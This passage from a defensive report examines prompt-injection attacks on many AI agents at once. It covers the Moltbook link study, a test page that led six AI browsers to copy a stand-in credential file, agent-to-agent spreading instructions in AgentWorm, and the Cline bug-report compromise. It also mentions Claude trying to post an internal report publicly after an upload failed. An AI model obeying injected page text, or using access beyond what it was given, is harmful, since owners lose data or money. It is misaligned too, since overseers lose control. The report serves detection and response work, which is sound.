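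The number of agents is also uncertain. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agents in its results but "hundreds" in its conclusion. One agent may appear under several internet addresses if its connection changes, and several agents in one office may share an address. A visitor log also doesn't prove that an agent opened the link, rather than a curious person or some other program. Several agents may also have the same owner, since the researchers found it easy to run many accounts from one place and suspected that others were doing the same. They consider their count a lower bound on the number of active agents because most posts disappeared from view quickly.

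Opening a link is also a mild action. An agent browsing a social network might reasonably follow a link in a post that interests it, as a person would, but refuse to spend its owner's money or send away a password. The study shows agents opening links, but it doesn't show them taking these more serious actions.

Some agents republished variations of the researchers' posts. If other agents then followed links in those copies, some of the visits counted came from agent-to-agent spread. The study doesn't separate these visits from the rest, and responders to a real attack would face the same problem.

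### Scheduled check-ins

Agents on Moltbook visit the site without prompting from their owners. The instructions for joining encourage each agent to set up a "heartbeat", a routine that runs every 30 minutes by default. Each time it runs, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's website and follows it. The file suggests checking messages and looking at new posts, which is how agents came across the researchers' links.

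The file is potentially much more dangerous than any post. A post has to persuade an agent to do something its owner didn't ask for, but the owner, or the agent acting for the owner, has already agreed to consult the file. Every agent with the default settings downloads the same file, and whoever controls the website can change its contents.

In January 2026, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warned that users had better hope Moltbook's owner never turned on them and nobody broke into the site. Zenity Labs used only posts, so its results don't show how agents would respond to a malicious change in the file. The agents might still refuse an obviously harmful instruction.

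The schedule would leave responders very little time. If check-ins are spread evenly, half of the running agents will download a changed file within 15 minutes, and all of them within 30. If the site's owner notices the change after an hour and restores the original, that protects agents that were switched off, but every other agent will already have read the malicious version, probably twice. Responders have a better chance with an ordinary web page, because agents visit it only when somebody's task leads them there.

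### One page, six browsing tools

A June 2026 test by LayerX, a browser security company, is closer to the case of one document and many agents. Its researchers built a proof-of-concept page and tried it on several AI browsing tools. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists six: the browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet, Genspark, Sigma and Fellou, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

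All six agents failed. In the demonstration, the agent went from the researchers' page to a private code repository where the user was signed in, and copied out a harmless text file that stood in for login credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, none of the agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules. LayerX warned that a real attacker could have chosen any other site where the user was signed in. LayerX reported that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas, but other companies' responses varied.

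All six products failed, which looks like strong correlation across companies. Some of that may come from shared models, since a company can build its browser around a model bought from another company. The researchers were trying to make a page that worked, so the result shows that such a page can exist but not how many attackers could make one. The uneven fixes may matter most to a responder, because one company's patch protects only its own users and the same page still works on any unpatched product.

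Researchers now frequently demonstrate attacks on AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four demonstrations by separate research teams within ten days in July, with targets ranging from Claude for Chrome to agents' stored memories. In October, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a problem with AGENTS.md, a file in which software projects leave instructions for coding agents. Every copy of a project can include this file, so a malicious version could expose the agents of everyone who downloads the project.

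### Has one document harmed many agents?

Separate counts of agents exposed, compromised and harmed show how much is missing from the public cases.

| Case | Exposed | Compromised | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites described by Google, Unit 42 and Sewani | Unknown | None known | None known |
| Fake documentation site found by Zscaler | 26 models in tests; unknown elsewhere | 4 in tests; none known elsewhere | None known |
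| Moltbook posts by Zenity Labs | Unknown | Hundreds, perhaps over 1,000 | None, because the link was harmless |
| Test page by LayerX | 6 products | 6 products | None, because the file was harmless |

None of these cases shows one web document causing damage through many independently owned agents. Two real incidents did more damage but worked differently. Users of the coding assistant Cline received a tampered software release, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems weren't following a malicious document.

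The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* states that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, and classes the harm as real rather than potential. Zscaler showed only that the sites existed and that some models paid in a sandbox. It may have contributed to the mistake by describing its test results as "measurable real-world impact". Anyone who counts incidents from such a database should check each entry against the original report.

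### What under-reporting could hide

Researchers could easily have missed a malicious page. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* warns that a site could serve malicious text only to AI agents and show a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Searches for known phrases also miss unfamiliar wording and often miss text in other languages.

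Victims may miss the damage too. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have asked for only $1 to $5 so the payments would avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). If a page like that led 5,000 agents to pay $3 each, the attacker would collect $15,000, but each owner would lose too little to justify an investigation. Most would probably assume their agent had made a mistake or they had forgotten a subscription.

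The chance that an attack goes unreported depends on how many owners it harms and how likely each one is to report it. Suppose one harmed owner in 1,000 notices the damage, traces it to a web page and tells the public. An attack that harmed 200 owners would then go unreported about 82% of the time, and one that harmed 5,000 less than 1% of the time. Copying private data leaves fewer signs than taking money. If only one owner in 100,000 reported it, an attack that harmed 5,000 would go unreported about 95% of the time. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also counts an attack as reported after a single report, but someone would have to connect reports from at least two victims to recognise an attack on a fleet.

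Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find, as Reid and colleagues observed. But security companies are looking for these attacks and have a commercial interest in publicising them. They have written at length about malicious pages that no agent is known to have obeyed, so they would be unlikely to ignore one that had emptied thousands of accounts. If thousands of people lost their files on the same afternoon, they would also complain in public, whether or not they knew the cause.

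I think a large, destructive attack of this kind would probably have become public by now. We can be much less confident that we would have heard about attacks that caused small payments, and hardly confident at all about attacks that stole data.

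## What do worms and supply-chain attacks teach?

No known attack has yet harmed many independently owned agents through one web document, so responders have to learn from attacks on ordinary computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next across a network, so it is a good comparison for agent-to-agent spread. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software before people install it. This is more like shared-source exposure, because the victims fetch the malicious version themselves from a source they trust.

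### How quickly the count grows

Under shared-source exposure, the number of compromised agents grows with the number of reads. If 20 of the 10,000 agents in the running example open the malicious page each minute, and the page compromises half of them, it compromises 10 agents a minute. The total reaches 300 after 30 minutes and 5,000 after 500 minutes, when every agent has read the page.

When a compromise spreads from agent to agent, each compromised agent can compromise more, so the count starts low and grows faster and faster. If it doubled every 30 minutes and nothing slowed it, one compromised agent would become 1,024 after five hours and more than 10,000 after about 6 hours and 40 minutes. The doubling time is invented, but it is roughly what would happen if agents checked a forum every 30 minutes, as Moltbook's do by default, and each compromised agent passed the instructions to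 one new agent per check-in.

The growth has to slow eventually, because the attack runs out of agents. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), describe computer worms with the logistic model, which epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. If i is the fraction of vulnerable agents already compromised, its rate of growth is:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β (beta) is the number of others that one compromised agent would compromise per minute if all the rest were still untouched, and 1 − i is the share that really is untouched. At first that share is close to 1, and growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69 ÷ β. Later, compromised agents mostly reach others that are already compromised. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

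i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) ÷ [1 + e^(β(t − T))]

T is the time at which half the agents are compromised. A doubling time of 30 minutes gives a β of about 0.023 per minute. With that β, T is about 400 minutes if one agent in 10,000 is compromised at the start. The table assumes that the compromise can eventually spread to all 10,000 agents.

| Minutes | Compromised by one shared page | By spread, if doubling never slowed | By spread, logistic model |
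|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 16 | 16 |
| 240 | 2,400 | 256 | 250 |
| 360 | 3,600 | 4,096 | 2,900 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 10,300 | 5,100 |
| 500 | 5,000 | Over 100,000 | 9,100 |

For the first six hours, the shared page does more damage. But spread is harder to notice early on, and each hour of delay after someone notices lets it compromise more agents than the shared page would. For example, if nobody reports a problem until 1,000 agents are compromised, and responders then need an hour to stop the attack, the shared page is reported after 100 minutes and compromises 1,600 agents in total. Spread is reported after about five hours and compromises about 3,100. A second hour of delay would add another 600 agents with the shared page and about 3,300 with spread.

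A shared source isn't always this slow, since agents fetch some files, such as Moltbook's instructions, on a schedule.

The model also describes only an average outbreak. A worm that happens to find several victims in its first few minutes stays ahead of that average from then on. In 100 simulations of a worm resembling Code Red, which spread in 2001, Moore and colleagues found that after four hours the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80% in the worst few runs. They judged defences by the bad runs, since a defence built for the average would fail regularly.

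### What slowed the real worms

Robert T. Morris wrote the first malicious worm to cause widespread disruption. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), put its release at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. At 00:34 the next morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard University posted a warning that there "may be a virus loose on the Internet". By then, computers across the United States were slowing to a halt. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, the worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted work and internet connections for many days.

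Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a patch on 26 June 2001, but on 19 July a new version of the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. At its peak it infected over 2,000 a minute. Responders contributed little to ending the spread. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time, and start flooding a White House website with traffic.

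The worm began spreading again on 1 August, as programmed, and reached about 275,000 machines by midnight. The total was lower than in July, probably because some owners had installed the patch, but most had been slow to do so. Moore, Shannon and claffy checked a random sample of the infected machines every day. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and a public prediction that the worm would return. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after it did.

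Restarting a machine removed Code Red from its memory but left the flaw in place, so the worm could infect the same machine again. On 19 July the worm was spreading so fast that many machines caught it while their owners were installing the patch. An agent can likewise be compromised again if its owner restarts it with a clean memory and sends it back to finish the task that led it to the malicious page.

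Many owners did not know they were running a web server, because Microsoft's software had turned it on without telling them. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggested that they were on office computers that people switched off when they went home. The Log4Shell flaw caused similar trouble in 2021, when companies struggled to find which of their programs contained the vulnerable component. People who use an AI feature inside a larger product may likewise not think of themselves as running an agent, so they would not realize that a warning addressed to deployers of agents applied to them.

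Counting the infected machines was also hard. In the first half of August, Moore, Shannon and claffy saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers gave a machine a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted a dozen times. Zenity Labs' count of addresses on Moltbook has the same weakness.

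SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread about 250 times faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used, and infected at least 75,000 machines. It reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

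Even so, Slammer spread more slowly than the logistic model predicts. Starting from one machine and doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have reached 90% of its victims in under three minutes. But after about three minutes, the infected machines were sending enough traffic to use up their own networks' capacity, and some networks failed. The congestion slowed the worm. Although Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, the congestion also caused most of the harm, including cancelled flights and cash machines that stopped working.

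Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the traffic that Slammer used, a quick response by human standards. This relieved the congestion but protected almost no one from infection, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. The same team's *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) describes the human response as "ineffective".

The operators were also lucky that Slammer travelled over a channel hardly anyone needed for important work, so they could block all of it with little disruption. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out that if the worm had used ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Responders to a malicious web page usually face this harder problem. Blocking one obscure recipe site is easy, but if the malicious line is in a comment on a site that millions of agents use for work, blocking the whole site may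 do more harm than the attack.

A quieter worm than Slammer would have been harder to find. Slammer was easy to notice because infected machines kept sending traffic, although a flaw in how it picked targets made it hard to list every infected machine. Moore and colleagues think that if it had stopped after ten minutes and waited, just identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. An agent that read a malicious page last week, saved one line of it and has behaved normally since would be just as hard to find.

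### How fast and how widely containment must work

*Internet Quarantine* estimates how quickly defenders would have needed to act. It simulates a worm with Code Red's characteristics spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines. The first simulations assume a perfect defence in which every machine on the internet takes part.

To hold the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines over a day, defenders who blocked infected machines by their addresses had to block each one within 20 minutes of its infection. Defenders who instead filtered out any message containing the worm's code had about two hours. They had longer because one description of the code is enough to stop every copy, while each newly infected machine has to be blocked separately.

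The 20 minutes is also about how long an infected machine took to find its first victim. If defenders stop each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. For agents, the same limit is 1 ÷ β. With the β from the running example, each compromised agent compromises a new one about every 43 minutes at first. The total doubles sooner because the new ones spread the instructions too. Suspending each compromised agent within 43 minutes would stop the growth, provided someone found every one in time.

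Defenders have much less time to stop a faster worm. To keep a worm ten times as fast as Code Red from infecting more than 10% of machines, they would have to block addresses within 3 minutes or filter the worm's code within 18. For a worm a hundred times as fast, even filters would have to be in place within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues conclude that people can't respond this quickly by hand, and that defences have to detect and react to worms automatically.

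The researchers then tested defences that covered only some networks. When 75% of customer networks, chosen at random, filtered the worm after two hours, it still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When only the 40 largest networks filtered it, including in traffic passing through them, it infected fewer than 5%. The large networks carry traffic between all the others, so the ten largest covered almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines. But even if the 100 largest networks had reacted instantly, a worm ten times as fast as Code Red would have infected at least 18% of machines through the few routes they didn't cover.

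This is an argument for involving the companies through which many agents get their pages, such as search and page-fetching providers. A few of them could probably protect more agents than thousands of deployers acting separately. Rival companies would have to work together during an emergency, but the Conficker Working Group later showed that this was possible for a worm. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can also receive the same text by email or in a shared file, without going through a search provider.

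### Self-spreading instructions in test beds

Researchers have shown in test beds that malicious instructions can spread by themselves from one agent to another. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also tested several defences in *AgentWorm*, using unmodified copies of OpenClaw on isolated private networks. OpenClaw is the assistant that many Moltbook agents run on, and its security settings are typical of what an ordinary deployer might have.

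| Defence | Agent stored the instructions | Agent carried out the harmful step | Agent passed the instructions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricting which commands the agent can run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Running the agent's tools in a sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the end of the session, the sandbox, an isolated environment, discarded any changes the agent had made to its own files, so the malicious instructions could not persist. Restricting commands prevented the damage but not the spread, so the agents became what Zhang and colleagues call asymptomatic carriers. A responder who saw the damage stop after applying this restriction might reasonably think the incident was over, but the agents would still be passing the instructions along. The damage could start again if someone lifted the restriction.

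The researchers also tried adding warnings to the agents' standing instructions, taken from advice that OpenClaw users share with each other. The strictest warnings lowered the success rate of the whole cycle from 65% to 37%. But the warnings and the malicious instructions ended up in the same file, and the model often gave them equal weight.

Few people seem to use the setting that worked. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. None of the files turned on the sandbox. Three files restricted commands, and 51 required a login from anyone connecting to the agent. A login doesn't help here, because the malicious text arrives while the agent is working for its rightful owner. The published files may not represent private ones, and many of those examined were templates or backups rather than configurations of running agents.

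Cleaning up agents without closing the route between them may achieve little. Zhang and colleagues modelled 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per round of messages. Even when owners cleaned half of all compromised agents in every round, between 37% and 58% of agents were compromised at any time, depending on the model they used, because cleaned agents received the malicious instructions again. When each agent had only one contact per round, the same rate of cleaning ended the outbreak. The simulation is simple and assumes that all agents are equally well connected, but its results agree with what happened during Code Red, when machines that people had restarted were infected again.

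The sandbox result applies only to spread. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the soup agent from buying mustard, because the purchase happened in the user's supermarket account. The agent only had to follow the page's instructions once, in a single session.

### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

Programmers usually build on packages, ready-made pieces of software that they download from public registries. The main registry for the JavaScript language is npm, which GitHub owns. An infected package can reach many machines without searching for them, because programmers and automated build systems routinely download it.

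In mid-September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It stole credentials from the machines of people who installed an infected package. If those people published packages of their own, the worm used their credentials to release infected versions of those too. It combined shared-source exposure with spread, because each infected package exposed everyone who downloaded it, and some of those people's packages became new sources.

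Programmers and security companies noticed the suspicious releases on 15 September. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the malware. On 23 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert advising programmers to replace all their credentials. GitHub controlled the npm registry, so it could withdraw a package for everyone, which no one could do for Code Red. The web has no such registry, but a platform that distributes plug-ins for agents could withdraw a malicious plug-in in a similar way.

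Withdrawing the packages didn't retrieve the stolen credentials. A second wave in late November infected hundreds more packages, and the security company Wiz counted over 25,000 affected code repositories. A month later, thieves published a tampered version of a browser extension belonging to Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, and took about $8.5 million from its users. Trust Wallet linked the theft to credentials exposed in the November wave. The infected packages had been withdrawn well before the theft, so anyone who closed the incident once they were withdrawn would have closed it too early.

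### The CrowdStrike update

The fastest of these incidents was an accident caused by CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. At 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers' machines a routine update to the data its software uses to recognise threats. The update contained an error that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines, or more than 100,000 for every minute it was available.

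Nobody needed special tools to detect the problem because users saw their machines stop working. CrowdStrike also knew which file was responsible and fully controlled its distribution. Responders to an attack on agents would be very lucky to have either advantage.

The withdrawal protected machines that were off or offline during those 78 minutes, but it did little for those that had already crashed. Most crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. Somebody had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often in person, and needed a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. On 25 July, nearly a week after the withdrawal, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

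CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in its checking software had let the faulty update through. The company had sent updates of this kind to all its customers at once, and promised to release them in stages in future. If it had sent this one to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have had an obvious reason to stop. A deployer who changes the instructions or model behind thousands of agents can limit the damage from a mistake in the same way. Staging doesn't protect agents from a malicious web page, because the attacker decides when to change the page and every visitor sees the change.

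### The Cline compromise

The Cline incident connects the older kind of attack to AI agents. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up a second AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports from the public. Someone placed malicious instructions in one of those reports, and credentials for publishing Cline's software were then stolen. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, describes his attempts to warn the company in *Clinejection* (2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the intruder's actions from public records.

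| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan tries a Cline developer, then the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | The intruder submits the malicious bug report |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only an automatic ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
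| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous message saying that stolen credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all of them |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes an unauthorised release with a credential that still works |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, and withdraws its support for the bad one seven minutes later |

The intruder acted nearly four weeks after Khan's first report and 12 days before publication on 9 February, so publication can't have prompted the theft. Bargury thinks the intruder learned of the weakness from a public copy of the project that Khan was using for tests. If so, the private reporting wasn't completely private. Cline still had 27 days in which a reply would probably have prevented the theft, and it later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

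Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that when the company did respond, staff deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. The management page they then checked showed no active credentials because it didn't list the exposed one. Trying to use the exposed credential would have revealed the mistake. The anonymous warning on 10 February gave staff a second chance to find it. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential after replacing it.

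*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the unauthorised release after 14 minutes. Earlier releases had come from an automated system that left proof of where each one was built. This one came from an individual account without that proof, so StepSecurity's software could flag it as unusual without knowing what it did. But StepSecurity couldn't withdraw another company's product. The release appeared at 3:26 a.m. in California, and people could download it for about eight hours.

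The compromised Cline package was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. According to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, people normally download the package about 90,000 times a week, or roughly 4,300 times in eight hours. So the attacker got these downloads from ordinary traffic, without doing anything special to attract victims. At a steady rate, only about 120 of them would have come in the 14 minutes before StepSecurity raised the alarm. The number of people affected is uncertain because automated systems also download packages and one person may download a package several times.

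The release was almost harmless, apparently by the intruder's choice. It contained Cline's usual program, unchanged, and an added instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The official notice, GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low and describes OpenClaw as legitimate software. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission, because it can run commands, read files and keep working in the background after a restart. Both assessments are reasonable, since the notice rates what this release did and Likhith is concerned with what someone could do with OpenClaw afterwards. The risk to any one machine depends on whether OpenClaw was running and what it could reach.

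Updating Cline replaced the bad version but left OpenClaw on the machine, so users had to remove it separately. Those who updated without reading the notice may still have an AI agent on their computers that they never asked for.

Cline also had to find out whether the intruder had tampered with anything else. It compared every release from 21 December to 17 February, across four distribution channels, with its source code and build records, and found no other unauthorised version. It has stopped using long-lived npm credentials.

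In this case a malicious bug report compromised one agent in Cline's own systems, and that agent's access led to thousands of downloads. An investigator who looked only for agents that had seen the report would have found that one and missed everyone who installed the release.

### What carries over to agents

Agents are unlikely to spread anything as fast as Slammer did. Slammer could infect a machine with one tiny message, but an agent has to read a text, run a large model and take an action, which usually takes seconds or minutes. Many agents also wait for a user or a scheduled check-in. An attack therefore seems more likely to spread over hours, as Code Red did, than over minutes. If a malicious page would compromise 5,000 agents at a rate of 10 a minute, human responders who take it down after two hours still prevent 3,800 of those compromises. They can't do much about a file that every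 agent fetches within half an hour, or an update that reaches millions of machines in 78 minutes. For these cases, somebody has to decide beforehand what a system may block or pause without waiting for a person.

Blocking the malicious content should still work better than suspending compromised agents one at a time, at least while the content stays the same. *Internet Quarantine* notes that filters lose their advantage against a worm whose code changes with every copy, because the filter needs a new description for each one. Ordinary language is easy to rephrase, and agents often summarise or reword what they pass on. A filter for exact wording is therefore more useful against one page that thousands of agents read than against instructions that agents pass to each other.

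Patches don't carry over nearly as well. A patched web server was immune to Code Red, however many times the worm tried to infect it. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, an updated agent is only less likely to follow the page's instructions. The logistic model also treats each machine as either vulnerable or not, whereas an agent that ignores the instructions today may follow them tomorrow. If each read independently has a 50% chance of compromising an agent, the page compromises about 5,000 of the 10,000 agents once they have all read it, and about 7,500 once they have all read it twice. Responders shouldn't rule out an agent because it ignored the instructions the first time if it may have read the page again.

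Cline could show that the program inside the bad release was unchanged by comparing it with an official copy. Deployers can check an agent's software and standing instructions the same way. An agent's memory is harder to check because it changes with every task and nobody publishes a correct version.

The lessons about repair from worms and supply-chain attacks apply to agents almost unchanged. Taking down the mustard page wouldn't cancel the orders. If the page had instead led agents to send out passwords, those passwords would keep working until their owners changed them, and the owners would first have to learn that their agents had read the page.

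## How would anyone notice?

Microsoft warns that a company may first hear about an AI incident from social media or customer complaints, because many organisations haven't set up their AI systems to record signs of trouble. The mustard page would be especially easy to miss, because each household sees only one unwanted jar. Responders are much more likely to notice the attack by comparing many agents than by studying one.

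### Signs from one agent

An agent that has followed instructions on a malicious page may behave unusually. It may use a tool the task doesn't need, as when a recipe agent opens the user's email. It may also contact a server or account it has never dealt with before, or take an action unrelated to the request. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes an "out-of-role action rate" as one measure of security. CoSAI advises organisations to establish what normal behaviour looks like first, to reduce false alarms.

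Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks for harmful actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown site, the classifier can block the attempt without identifying the page that prompted it.

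A blocked action doesn't prove that anyone attacked the agent, because agents also do odd things on their own. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. At that rate, a fleet running a million sessions a day would have about 100,000 to investigate daily.

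Users can't be relied on to notice a compromised agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

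A successful attack may also look normal in the logs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that once a hijacked agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, with "no after-the-fact signal to find".

### Patterns across a fleet

A compromise that doesn't show in a single log may be clear when 300 logs are compared. If hundreds of unrelated agents buy the same mustard soon after reading the same recipe, that is suspicious even though each purchase looks normal. It is also suspicious if agents at many companies all start sending data to one new address within an hour. However, each party sees only part of the pattern.

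| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agent's task, sources and actions | Whether strangers' agents did the same |
| Platform | Sources and actions of all the agents it hosts | Agents on other platforms |
| Lab | Text entering and leaving the models it serves, across many platforms | Models that others run, and the eventual damage |
| Search or page-fetching provider | Which agents received the page, and when its text changed | What the agents did next |
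| Receiving service, such as the supermarket | A sudden rise in orders for one mustard | Which page the customers' agents had read |

The supermarket may not know that agents placed the orders. Anthropic found that its servers couldn't distinguish requests from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, from those of any other program using the same service. The deployer may also see less than the table suggests. Cowork runs code in a sealed virtual machine, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer but also prevents the deployer's security software from monitoring what happens inside. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

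Platforms and labs are probably best placed to connect a source with what agents did after reading it. Microsoft already does a version of this within a single company. Its security product, Defender, can raise an alert about an injection in the Copilot assistant and trace it to an infected file in SharePoint, a document-sharing service. For a wider view, Microsoft combined patterns on the public web with signals from Defender and found many real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants.

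### Counting alerts by source

Even a poor detector becomes useful when someone counts its alerts by source. Suppose a platform's agents complete a million runs a day, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal runs, or about 1,000 a day, and catches 5% of compromised ones. Half an hour after the mustard page goes up, 600 agents have read it and 300 are compromised, which adds about 15 real alarms. If the attack stopped there, about one in 70 of the day's alarms would be real, and an analyst checking them in random order might give up before finding a real one.

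Suppose the platform groups its alarms by the document each agent had read. A harmless page read by 600 agents should produce 0.6 false alarms on average, while the mustard page produces about 15 alarms.

To choose a threshold, the platform needs to know how often a harmless page would collect several flags by chance. If false flags are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

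P(k flags) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ (lambda) is the expected number of false flags, 600 × 0.1% = 0.6. The probabilities of zero to four flags add up to 99.96%, so about one harmless page in 2,500 gets five or more by chance. The mustard page would get its fifth flag after about ten minutes, when it had compromised roughly 100 agents.

A false-alarm rate of one in 2,500 is still too high for anyone who watches enough pages. A million harmless pages with 600 readers each would raise about 400 false alarms. Those pages would have 600 million reads in total, so this is a problem for a large search provider or lab. If each of the platform's million daily runs reads one page, at most about 1,700 pages can have 600 readers, and they would raise less than one false alarm a day.

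The larger company could wait for eight flags instead of five. This would cut its expected false alarms from 400 to less than one, but delay the real alarm by about six minutes, during which the page would compromise another 60 agents. The delay is much longer for a platform that sees only part of the fleet. If it hosts a tenth of the agents, it gets a real flag about every 20 minutes and needs about 100 minutes to reach five. By then the page has compromised about 1,000 agents across all platforms.

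### When errors cluster by source

The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but they often aren't. Every agent that opens a harmless page sees much the same text, so a detector that misjudges the page once will probably misjudge it again. Most of the first matches in Google's web search, for example, were harmless pages about prompt injection.

In the worst case, the 0.1% false-positive rate would mean that the detector always flags one harmless page in 1,000 and never flags the rest. Of a million pages, 1,000 would then each collect 600 flags from 600 readers. The mustard page, with 15 flags, would rank below all of them, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch them.

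Someone can review such a page once and ignore its flags until the text changes. The page's flag history also helps. A security article will have collected flags since the day it appeared, while a recipe page that had none last week and 15 this morning deserves attention. The strongest evidence is what the agents did after reading the page, because agents that read an article about injection mostly summarise it, while the compromised agents that read the mustard page all buy mustard.

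Missed attacks can cluster as well. A 5% catch rate could mean that the detector catches one in 20 compromised agents regardless of which page they read, or that it catches every agent compromised by one malicious page in 20 and none compromised by the other 19. Counting detections by source can't reveal those 19 pages, because they produce no detections.

This matters most when the detector and the agents run on the same model and so may share a weakness. In March 2026, Anthropic's action classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and monitored other Claude models. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Anthropic reduces the risk by hiding web pages from the classifier, so the same text can't directly mislead both the agent and the classifier. A supermarket's sales figures are a useful second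 source because they don't depend on any language model.

### How well do detectors perform?

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 injection detectors on the text that agents receive from their tools. He replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated test environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model or any attack, so every output was harmless. He then planted known test injections and replayed the calls again. He also used BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming answers with injections added.

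| Detector | False positives on harmless outputs, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% / 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% / 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% / 10.1% | 0.7% |

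The false-positive column uses each detector's normal setting. For the other two columns, Liu adjusted each detector until it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts in that test. An older detector, JasperLS, flagged 93.1% of harmless τ-bench outputs. PIGuard gave its highest score to a bank tool's message confirming a password change, so it would probably score that message the same way for every customer who changes a password.

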